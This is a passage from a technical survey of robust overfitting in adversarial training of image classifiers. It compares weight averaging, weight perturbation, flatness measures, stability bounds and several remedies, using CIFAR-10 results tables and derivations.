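These ADR networks use the average only as a teacher. Since training maintains the average anyway, one can also evaluate it directly at no extra cost. Wu, Wang and Chen compared the effects on CIFAR-10, separately and together, and included AWP. The figures are for AutoAttack at the best checkpoint:

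| Method | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.81% | 52.12% |
| Averaging | 49.93% | 53.97% |
| ADR | 50.38% | 53.25% |
| Averaging + ADR | 50.85% | 54.10% |
| Averaging + AWP | 50.72% | 55.01% |
| Averaging + AWP + ADR | 51.18% | 55.26% |

Averaging alone gained 1.1 points on the small network and nearly two on the large one, in line with the results from 2020. Adding ADR to averaging gained another 0.9 points on the small network but only 0.1 on the large one, so most of ADR's benefit on the large network overlaps with averaging's. ADR's settings had been tuned on the small network, which may have held it back on the large one. On CIFAR-100, adding ADR to averaging and AWP helped more, gaining 1.1 and 0.9 points.

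Adding AWP to weight averaging gave further gains of 0.8 and 1.0 points. These gains suggest that much of AWP's benefit is separate from that of averaging, although Gowal and colleagues had suspected that the two might have similar effects.

Wu, Wang and Chen also compare ADR with earlier methods that soften labels or keep predictions consistent over time. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, three of these methods scored between 26.03% and 26.36%, while ADR combined with weight averaging and AWP scored 28.50%. ADR alone scored 26.87% and weight averaging alone scored 26.27%, so averaging did about as well as the three earlier methods, though in a different set-up.

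### Averaging as a substitute for a lower learning rate

In 2025, Ajroldi and colleagues ran a much larger test of weight averaging, though not with adversarial training. It covered seven tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition, with well-tuned baselines. Networks with averaged weights reached the target score in a mean of 78% of the usual number of steps, but their best scores were only slightly better. The averaged network performed much like one whose learning rate had fallen sooner. This may explain why averaging helped most early in a run and less towards the end, when the learning rate was already low.

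This matters for adversarial training because the learning rate drop causes both the jump in robust accuracy and the decline that follows. If averaging alone could produce the jump, a trainer might avoid the overfitting by not dropping the learning rate. Gowal and colleagues' training curves suggest that averaging can produce only part of the jump. Their averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy under PGD-40 early in the run, while early-stopped plain training reached 53.87% under a similar attack. Ajroldi and colleagues likewise found that averaging could not fully replace a falling learning rate, and that using both worked best.

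## Does flatness explain why these methods work?

One explanation for why methods as different as early stopping, AWP, extra data and weight averaging all work is that each finds a flatter minimum of the adversarial loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* made this claim in 2020 for early stopping, TRADES, MART and extra unlabelled images, and Izmailov and colleagues had already made a similar case for averaging in ordinary training. The 2020 paper's evidence was a set of plots, which are hard to compare by eye. A year later, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measured flatness numerically and found that it correlated strongly with low adversarial loss on test images. Larger studies have since found much weaker links, and no one has shown that flatness itself causes the gain in robustness.

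### Two measures of flatness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele measure how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights w shift by ν. The average-case measure uses random shifts:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The worst-case measure uses the most harmful shift:

$$F_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\nu}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y) - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

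A lower value means a flatter minimum. In both cases, the shift in each layer is at most a fixed fraction ξ of that layer's weights, as in AWP.

To measure average-case flatness, Stutz and colleagues drew ten random weight shifts with ξ = 0.5 and ran a new PGD-20 attack after each one. To measure worst-case flatness, they searched for the weight shift and the image alterations together, over 20 steps with ten restarts. A much smaller ξ is enough here because the loss climbs steeply in the worst direction. The paper gives two values for this smaller ξ, 0.00075 and 0.003, and the reported results match 0.003.

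As with AWP, the limit is relative because rescaling a layer can leave every prediction unchanged. In *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele multiplied all the convolutional weights of a trained ResNet-18 by 0.5 or 2, a change that the batch normalisation after each of those layers cancels. They then compared their measures with a common measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights.

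| Weights multiplied by | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 | 39.1% |
| 1 | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 39.0% |
| 2 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 | 39.0% |

The eigenvalue changes about fourfold each time, as calculus predicts. If L(sw) = L(w) for every scale s, differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L(sw) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\nabla^2 L(w)$$

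Halving the weights therefore quadruples the curvature without changing the network's robustness. The two relative measures hardly change. The small differences in the average-case column come from random sampling, so a gap of about 0.1 between two networks means little.

### The evidence that flatter networks are more robust

In a 150-epoch run of plain adversarial training, robustness peaked at epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. After that, the adversarial loss on test images rose, and both measures rose with it. Early stopping also gave a flatter network with every training method whose robustness it improved.

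Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss. The next table shows some of these networks at their last checkpoints, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Label noise gives some training images random labels, weight clipping caps the size of every weight, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find wide valleys in the loss.

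| Method | Robust training accuracy | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.0% |
| AWP | 56.9% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% |
| Label noise | 70.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 43.8% |
| Weight clipping | 61.0% | 0.41 | 4.57 | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 43.3% |
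| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% |
| Weight averaging | 90.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 38.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% |

Extra images and AWP fit the claim that flatness explains why these methods work, and fit it well, since both produced flatter minima and more robust networks. Weight averaging doesn't fit, because the averaged network was 2.8 points more robust than the plain one but no flatter on the average-case measure and only slightly flatter on the worst-case measure.

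### Where the pattern breaks down

Most of the pattern comes from the difference between networks that fitted their training images closely and networks that did not. Of the 19 methods in the full results, nine ended with robust training accuracy of 70% or less, and all nine had an average-case rise of 0.50 or less. Within that group, flatness predicts robust accuracy poorly, as Entropy-SGD gave the network that was both the flattest and the least robust.

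The other ten networks reached at least 79% on their training images. Their average-case rise varied threefold, from 0.57 to 1.71, but apart from TRADES their robust test accuracy stayed between 37.2% and 40.2%. The three sharpest networks, which used smooth activation functions, were at least as robust as the plain one. Flatness may therefore be mainly a sign that a network has not fitted its training images too closely. TRADES is the best counterexample, since it fitted its training images closely and was still flatter and more robust than plain training.

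The worst-case results also fit the claim poorly. AWP targets the worst case, so worst-case flatness should be the better guide to robustness, but its correlation with adversarial test loss was only 0.54. Noise may be part of the reason, since it weakens any correlation. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their plain network, its worst-case rise changed from 6.49 to 5.1, and the measure was even noisier at larger values of ξ.

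AWP was an outlier because its network looked particularly sharp in plots along the most harmful directions, although its worst-case rise in the table is lower than that of plain training. The two results are compatible because the plots extend to shifts of 2.5% of each layer's weights, about eight times as far as the measurements in the table. AWP trained against shifts of 1%, so it may flatten the loss close to the trained weights and leave it steep further out.

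Flatness of the ordinary loss, measured on unaltered images, had a correlation of 0.27 with adversarial test loss. The correlation is strong only when the flatness measure includes the attack. Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness on the same test images they used to measure adversarial loss. The relationship was weaker but still visible on training images, which are the ones that matter for the theory because a trainer can flatten only the training loss.

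Even if flatness predicted the generalisation gap perfectly, it would not fully explain robust accuracy, which also depends on how well the network fits its training images. Wu and colleagues found that the early-stopped network was the flattest of the five they compared but not the most robust, because it had learned less from its training images.

### Above a loss of 2.3, lower loss brings little accuracy

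The correlation of 0.85 is with adversarial loss, and the SiLU results showed that a network can have a lower loss without classifying more images correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that guesses evenly gives each a probability of 1/10 and has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3. If an image's loss is above 2.3, the correct class has a probability below 1/10, so some other class must have a higher probability and the network misclassifies the image.

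Suppose a network gives the correct label of an attacked image a probability of 0.001, so the loss is 6.9. Raising that probability to 0.05 cuts the loss to 3.0, but the network still misclassifies the image, only with less confidence.

Averages over many images behave similarly. In the plain run, adversarial loss on test images rose to around 4, mostly because of very high losses on misclassified images. Stutz and colleagues plotted robust error against adversarial loss for all their networks and found a bend near a loss of 2.3. Reductions in loss came with clear gains in robust accuracy below that point, but only small gains above it.

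Label noise and label smoothing train the network towards the same softened targets on average, and both lowered the adversarial loss late in training. But label noise ended with 43.8% robust accuracy and label smoothing with 38.8%. Some of the correlation between flatness and adversarial loss may therefore reflect how confident overfitted networks are in their wrong predictions, and that confidence has little effect on robust accuracy.

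### Larger tests of flatness as a predictor

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested flatness on a much larger scale in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, batch size, augmentation, extra data, early stopping and use of AWP. They checked which measures, computed on the training images, tracked the robust generalisation gap under PGD-10.

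They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. For average-case flatness as Stutz and colleagues define it, τ was −0.36, so the flatter network had the larger gap in about 68% of pairs, the reverse of what the flatness theory predicts. Two versions of worst-case sharpness, measured on attacked images, gave −0.22 and −0.25.

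These negative values don't show that flatness is harmful. The collection includes networks trained without any attack, which can have almost no gap because they are not robust even on their training images. Stutz and colleagues also looked mainly at adversarial test loss rather than the gap. Kim and colleagues agree that average-case flatness predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap.

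Adversarial loss on the training images predicted the gap far better than flatness did, with τ = −0.78. Networks that fitted their attacked training images more closely had larger gaps. Among networks with similar training loss, Kim and colleagues found that flatness predicted the gap poorly, with τ shrinking to −0.12 for average-case flatness and to nearly zero for the two worst-case measures. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) also calls finding a reliable measure of robust generalisation a challenge.

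Flatness has been no better a guide to generalisation in recent tests with ordinary training. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested two hypotheses using measures that allow for rescaling of individual weights. The strong hypothesis was that flatness correlates with lower test error, and the weak one was that the flattest networks generalise well. Neither held for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, or for collections of fine-tuned image and language models.

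They also trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the setting here. Flatness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same augmentations. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first put the class scores on a common scale.

Higher learning rates did give flatter minima. In adversarial training, the loss landscape starts to sharpen just after the learning rate drops, so the lower rate itself might cause the sharpening, whether or not the network is overfitting.

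Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple linear model to show why average-case and worst-case flatness can disagree. With suitable scaling, the average-case measure equals the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, and the worst-case measure equals the largest of them. A model with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter in the average case than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its sum is 1 rather than 2, but it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 0.5. Which model generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or many, so no single measure of flatness can be right for every dataset.

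### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a direct mathematical link between flatness and robustness. They studied sharpness in a network's last layer, with weight matrix W. For an image x with features φ(x) and predicted class probabilities p, it is

$$\kappa(x) = \|W\|^2\,\|\varphi(x)\|^2 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

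The sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident. It is 0.5 when the network splits its probability evenly between two classes and 0.02 when its confidence is 99%, so sharpness falls by a factor of 25 if nothing else changes. The formula does not include the correct label, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image is just as flat there as one that is confidently right.

Walter and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions and into wide, flat ones where the network is confident but wrong. They concluded that flatness around an image protects it against small changes but does not rule out an adversarial example further away.

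Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out a gap in even the guarantee for small alterations, because the proof leaves out the slope of the loss at individual images. At a minimum of the loss, these slopes average to zero, but individual slopes can be nonzero. For example, with three identical training inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the two slopes from label 1 exactly balance the one from label 0. Moving one of these inputs by 1% raised its loss by more than 210 times the amount the published bound allows.

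Opazo's corrected bound restores the missing term. If the features h move by d, then

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h) \;\le\; \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a small enough change, the slope matters more than the curvature, so flatness alone cannot guarantee robustness.

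A second problem affects attempts to test flatness by penalising sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer raises all the class scores equally, so the predictions don't change, but it can make the sharpness measure above arbitrarily large. In 45 paired tests, Opazo started with two versions of the same network that differed only by such a shift, and trained each for one step with this measure as a penalty. The two versions then made different predictions. The penalty therefore changes more than the flatness of the function the network computes.

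AWP and the measures used by Stutz and colleagues share this weakness in principle. They limit the perturbation to each layer according to the length of its weights, so a common shift that lengthens the last layer's weights allows larger perturbations there. How much this matters in real adversarial training is unknown.

### An experiment that could show cause

Flatness correlates with robustness in the networks trained by Stutz and colleagues. To be a useful predictor, flatness measured on training images would have to identify the more robust of two new networks, even when both fit their training images equally well. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it would do this poorly. For flatness to be a cause, changing it alone would have to change robustness.

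AWP comes closest to such an experiment, but it changes much else. In the table above, it cut robust training accuracy from 89.3% to 56.9%. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that AWP works by preventing memorisation of easy images rather than through flatness. Wu and colleagues' large random perturbations also flattened the landscape, but robust accuracy fell. The clearest example is Entropy-SGD. Stutz and colleagues found that it gave the flattest network of all by average-case flatness, but even with early stopping it reached 43.1% robust accuracy, against 45.4% for early-stopped plain training.

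A better experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint, saved just before the first learning rate drop. One run would continue as normal, and the others would use different methods to make the minimum flatter or sharper. All would keep the same learning rate and training images, and the comparison would use checkpoints with equal robust training accuracy. If flatness is a cause, the sharpened networks should be less robust on test images, and any two methods that produce the same flatness should give about the same gain. If a network trained with AWP were still more robust than an equally flat one, the extra robustness would have to come from something other than flatness.

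### Stability as an alternative theory

Other theoretical work studies the path of training instead of the shape of the minimum. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the trained network's loss on any test example by at most a small amount. The expected gap between training and test loss is then no larger than that amount, because the network doesn't depend much on any one example.

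Suppose two copies of a network train on sets that differ in one image, using one image per step in the same order. Let Δ be the distance between their weights and α the learning rate. When both copies train on the same image,

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le (1+\alpha\beta)\,\Delta_t + \alpha\eta$$

Here β limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and η allows for sudden jumps in the gradient. η is zero in ordinary training on a smooth loss. The gradient can jump in adversarial training because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the attacker's best alteration. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) showed that η grows in proportion to the attack radius. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, uses the same inequality but with η as the last term, which makes the inequality looser when the learning rate is below 1.

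The copies also drift apart when they reach the image that differs, which happens in one step out of n on average. If no gradient is longer than G, that step adds at most 2αG. Leaving out the factor 1 + αβ for simplicity, the expected distance after T steps is at most

$$\alpha T\Big(\eta + \frac{2G}{n}\Big)$$

The bound grows with every training step, which would explain why stopping early helps. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) proved that a similar bound grows with attack strength and training time when several connected learners train together. Their result covers only convex losses, which have no separate minima, and their experiments used logistic regression.

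The theory fits the timing of robust overfitting badly. With the standard 200-epoch schedule, about 95% of the simplified bound builds up before the first drop in the learning rate, but robust test accuracy declines only after that drop. The η term also does not shrink as n grows, whereas extra images largely removed the decline in practice. Neither point contradicts the mathematics, because a bound limits the gap but does not predict its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that uniform stability may be too strict a condition for large non-convex networks.

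The theory has nevertheless produced a remedy. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) removes the jumps by smoothing the adversarial loss ρ with a Moreau envelope:

$$M(w) = \min_{u}\Big\{\rho(u) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,\|u-w\|^2\Big\}$$

AWP minimises the highest loss near the current weights, whereas the Moreau envelope uses the lowest nearby loss, with a penalty for distance controlled by μ. Both reduce robust overfitting in practice, so training against the worst nearby weights can't be the only way to do it.

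## Other explanations of robust overfitting and the remedies built on them

Many researchers attribute robust overfitting to what the network learns late in training rather than to the shape of the minimum it reaches. Their proposed causes include the labels on attacked images, particular training images, the loss on unaltered images, the features the network relies on and the attack used in training. Several of their remedies produce a more robust network at the end of training than early stopping selects. This only weakly supports the explanations, because quite different explanations have led to similar remedies.

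### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

When adversarial training alters a picture of a cat, it keeps the label "cat". Chengyu Dong and colleagues, who ran the 1,000-epoch experiments, argue that this label is now partly wrong. If the correct probability of "cat" is 100% for the original picture but only 90% for the altered one, training on many such pictures with their old labels is like training with 10% of the labels wrong, which is a known cause of overfitting.

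They proved a lower bound on this label noise for a one-step attack on an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

$$\text{share of wrong labels} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label on unaltered images. L limits how steeply the classifier's probabilities can change, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities near an image. At small radii the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with the radius and shrinks as data quality improves.

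To isolate the effect of the labels, they attacked 5,000 training images once, using a robust network, and then trained a WRN-28-5 on the altered images with standard training. The network clearly overfitted when the attack radius was 16/255, but not when the images were unaltered. Gaussian noise, which shouldn't change the correct label, caused no overfitting even at 80/255. In adversarial training, overfitting was weaker at small radii. It was also weaker when they kept only the images whose labels an ensemble of networks predicted most confidently.

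The last result doesn't distinguish the effect of wrong labels from that of difficult images, because keeping only the confidently predicted images removes both. It is also debatable whether a perturbation of 8/255, which a person can hardly see, changes an image's true label probabilities much.

The remedy is knowledge distillation from a trained robust network. Chengyu Dong and colleagues automatically choose the temperature and the teacher's share of each label by minimising the cross-entropy on attacked validation images. With a PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.05% at the best checkpoint and 48.80% at the last, against 47.35% for the early-stopped baseline. Standard accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%. The method beat early stopping on both robust and standard accuracy, but it needs a second training run. With fixed settings taken from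 earlier work, robust accuracy at the last checkpoint was only 46.33%.

### Memorising the labels of hard images

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) began by testing whether a network can memorise attacked images. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so it had enough capacity to memorise them. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels, because its gradients change abruptly as the weights move. It converged when they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually switched to the adversarial loss.

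One explanation is that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot (unsoftened) labels. Some images lie close to a decision boundary, and a network should not be certain about their attacked versions. In plain training, the network fits the easier images first, then memorises the hard ones after the learning rate drops.

To check whether the dataset determines which images are hard, they trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by each network's adversarial loss. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.85, which means about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both. This shows that the same images are hard each time, but not that memorising them causes the decline.

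Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average pᵢ of the network's past predictions for each unaltered image xᵢ and adds a penalty to the adversarial loss:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f(x_i), \qquad \text{penalty} = w\,\|f(x_i') - \hat p_i\|^2$$

Here x′ᵢ is the attacked image, p̂ᵢ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises to 30 during training. The loss penalises the network for suddenly becoming certain about an image after many epochs of uncertain predictions.

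With a ResNet-18, temporal ensembling reached 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 49.62% at the last, against 47.74% for early-stopped plain training. The last checkpoint was more robust even though Yinpeng Dong and colleagues chose the baseline's checkpoint on the test set, which favours the baseline. The last checkpoint's standard accuracy was 82.79%, about one point below the early-stopped network's 83.75%. On SVHN, the last checkpoint scored 50.61%, four points above the early-stopped baseline.

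They also tried co-teaching, in which two networks each choose the images that the other trains on. It reached 49.60% at its best checkpoint and 48.49% at its last. Discarding suspect images helped, but less than keeping them and softening their targets.

### Images the network already fits

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), who also developed robust weight perturbation, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* by removing images from training. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out images with a small adversarial loss. The network still overfitted when they instead removed images with a large loss, starting around epoch 100. The harmful images were mainly those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. The researchers suggest that attacks on these images have become too weak for the network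 to learn anything useful from them.

But in their own results at small radii, there was no robust overfitting even though most training images had a small loss. Since a small loss can't be harmful in itself, they attribute robust overfitting only to losses that are small despite a strong attack.

Their method, MLCAT, raises the loss of any attacked image that falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class. One version multiplies the small losses until they reach the threshold. The other computes an adversarial weight perturbation from the small-loss images alone, much as robust weight perturbation does. The results below are for a PreActResNet-18:

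| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

The weight-perturbation version ended 2.3 points above the early-stopped baseline under AutoAttack. Loss scaling looked almost as good under PGD-20 but was about 20 points worse than the baseline under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues had expected this weakness and used loss scaling only to test their explanation, but it is a poor test because a network that never becomes very robust can't lose much robustness.

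The disagreement with the memorisation account may be smaller than it looks. A hard image has a large loss until the network memorises it, and a small loss afterwards. The images that Yu and colleagues found most harmful also went from a large loss to a small one. But removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 didn't prevent much of the overfitting, as it should have if hard images were the whole cause.

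Temporal ensembling and MLCAT's weight perturbation also seem to have much the same effect, since both prevent the network from becoming very confident about its training images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined the two in a ResNet-18 and found no further gain in robust accuracy. With weight perturbation alone, the network still gave the correct class an average probability of only about 40% on training images at epoch 200.

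### Images the network cannot learn robustly

In the newest explanation, from Lee and Chung in 2026, how hard an image is to learn depends on the network as well as the image. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They called a training image "robustly unlearnable" if all 60 misclassified it at their peak robust accuracy. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 5,217 were unlearnable for a ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. Wrong labels can't explain most of the ResNet-18's unlearnable images, since larger networks learned many of them.

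In this account, the network first learns the robust features it can represent. As its loss on the learnable images falls, their gradients shrink. The remaining gradients come mostly from unlearnable images, and the network can lower its loss on these only by memorising noise specific to each one. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images.

Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network that can't represent one of the two robust features in its data. Without unlearnable examples, the network's robust error on new learnable inputs approaches zero. With a small share of them, that error stays at about 50% or more, even though the network has learned the right feature for those inputs.

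They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of a ResNet-18's learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell and the generalisation gap widened. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause directly. However, the replacement also leaves the network with fewer useful examples, which could lower test accuracy by itself.

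The practical advice is to train with soft labels from a teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for complete certainty and 2.3 for an even guess among ten classes. They compared two teachers, with entropies of 1.88 and 0.06 on these images. At the last checkpoint, the first teacher's students averaged 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the second's averaged 40.68%. Teachers that were more robust themselves tended to produce less robust students.

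### Minimising the loss on unaltered images

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, looked at how the loss changes around each image. For a small alteration δ, the adversarial loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla^2 L(x)\,\delta$$

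The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, or clean loss. The others depend on the slope and curvature of the loss around that image, so adversarial training amounts to minimising the clean loss plus a penalty on slope and curvature. Li and Spratling argue that minimising the clean loss causes robust overfitting and that the penalty holds it back. As training continues, the loss becomes more curved around each image, and the alterations found by the training attack become weaker relative to those found by a 50-step attack. The penalty then weakens, and the slopes grow.

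They tested this by subtracting a fraction α of the clean loss from the adversarial loss during single-step training. As α rose from 0 to 1, the gap between training and test adversarial loss shrank. Penalising the slope in ordinary training also shrank the gap, but a smaller gap doesn't mean the network is more robust.

Other work supports the idea that unaltered images contribute to robust overfitting. When *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* added the clean loss, which is computed on unaltered images, to temporal ensembling and to MLCAT, standard accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell, and more training images ended up with a small loss. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a University of Sydney thesis that includes the MLCAT work, also traces robust overfitting to the natural data.

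Li and Spratling's remedy, AdvLC, penalises differences between the class scores of an image and its attacked version. It counts only the largest tenth of the differences in each batch and adds about 3% to training time. They compared it with direct penalties on slope and curvature, on a PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack. The last column gives the average slope of the loss around test images at the end of training.

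| Method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Standard, best | Standard, last | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.50% | 40.42% | 83.40% | 83.58% | 30.9 |
| Slope penalty | 46.45% | 41.90% | 81.43% | 83.50% | 21.2 |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 46.24% | 42.38% | 80.65% | 82.67% | 17.9 |
| AdvLC | 48.73% | 45.11% | 81.16% | 82.23% | 18.0 |
| AdvLC + weight averaging | 50.55% | 49.73% | 79.70% | 82.09% | 13.9 |

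The slope penalty follows most directly from the explanation, but it gained nothing over early stopping. AdvLC raised the peak by 2.2 points, but its last checkpoint was less robust than the early-stopped baseline. When weight averaging was added to AdvLC, the last checkpoint had 3.2 points more robust accuracy than that baseline and 1.3 points less standard accuracy. The comparison doesn't include weight averaging alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to AdvLC.

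The slopes fit the explanation poorly too. CURE and AdvLC produced almost the same slope, and CURE had the lower curvature, but AdvLC was more robust by 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and 2.7 at the last. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues likewise found that curvature around the inputs was a poor predictor of the robust generalisation gap.

### Losing features that classes share

Some features help to identify more than one class, as wheels do for automobiles and trucks. Wei and colleagues argue that a network learns these cross-class features early in adversarial training and later stops using them. A wheel raises the score for "truck" even when the picture shows an automobile, so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying only on features that belong to one class. It then loses information that would have helped it rule out the other eight classes.

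To measure this, they recorded how much each feature contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class, then added up the positive cosine similarities between classes. A higher total means classes share more features. For a PreActResNet-18, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. After catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, it was 2.1.

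The pattern doesn't establish a cause. At epoch 10 the network shared many more features than at the end of training, but its robust accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 42.5% at the end. Sharing might also fall simply because the network separates the classes more completely as it fits the labels.

Wei and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. A shared feature separates the correct class from only one of its two rivals, so the weaker of the two shared features limits the margin. Adversarial training therefore drops the shared features when the radius exceeds a threshold, which works out as

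$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

They also proved that shared features always help the classifier under attack, but this theorem compares the correct class with only one rival at a time. Take μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.36. Giving shared features the same weight as the class's own feature raises the chance of beating one particular rival from 58% to 61%. But it lowers the chance of beating both rivals, which correct classification requires, from 58% to 45%. In this model, training drops the shared features just when they stop helping, so the theory doesn't show that dropping them does harm.

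Wei and colleagues use the idea to explain why soft labels help, not to propose a new remedy. When a label gives an automobile some probability of being a truck, training no longer pushes the network to ignore wheels. In a network trained with knowledge distillation, the extent to which classes shared features barely changed between the best and last checkpoints.

### An attack with the wrong objective

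Unlike the explanations so far, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the training attack itself is at fault. Adversarial training uses cross-entropy in place of the classification error because the error jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy can serve as an upper bound on the error, so minimising it when training the model also limits the error. But the attack maximises cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error.

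For example, one alteration of an image might give the correct class a probability of 11% and every other class 10% or less. The network still classifies the image correctly, but its cross-entropy loss is 2.2. Another alteration might give the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so that the network misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first alteration and misses the one that fools the network.

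Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. Their attack, BETA, works in three steps:

1. For each wrong class j, search for the alteration that most increases the score of j minus the score of the correct class.
2. Keep the alteration with the largest difference. If the difference is positive, the network misclassifies the image.
3. Train the network with ordinary cross-entropy on that alteration.

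If the searches in the first step were perfect, BETA would find a successful attack whenever one existed. It is also strong in practice, coming within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine published networks. But each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so training on it takes nine searches instead of one.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 under APGD, with the best checkpoint chosen on validation images. BETA-AT is adversarial training with BETA, and the number is the count of attack steps.

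| Training method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Standard, best | Standard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, 10 | 44.36% | 42.62% | 83.71% | 83.21% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 44.32% | 44.12% | 85.37% | 85.30% |
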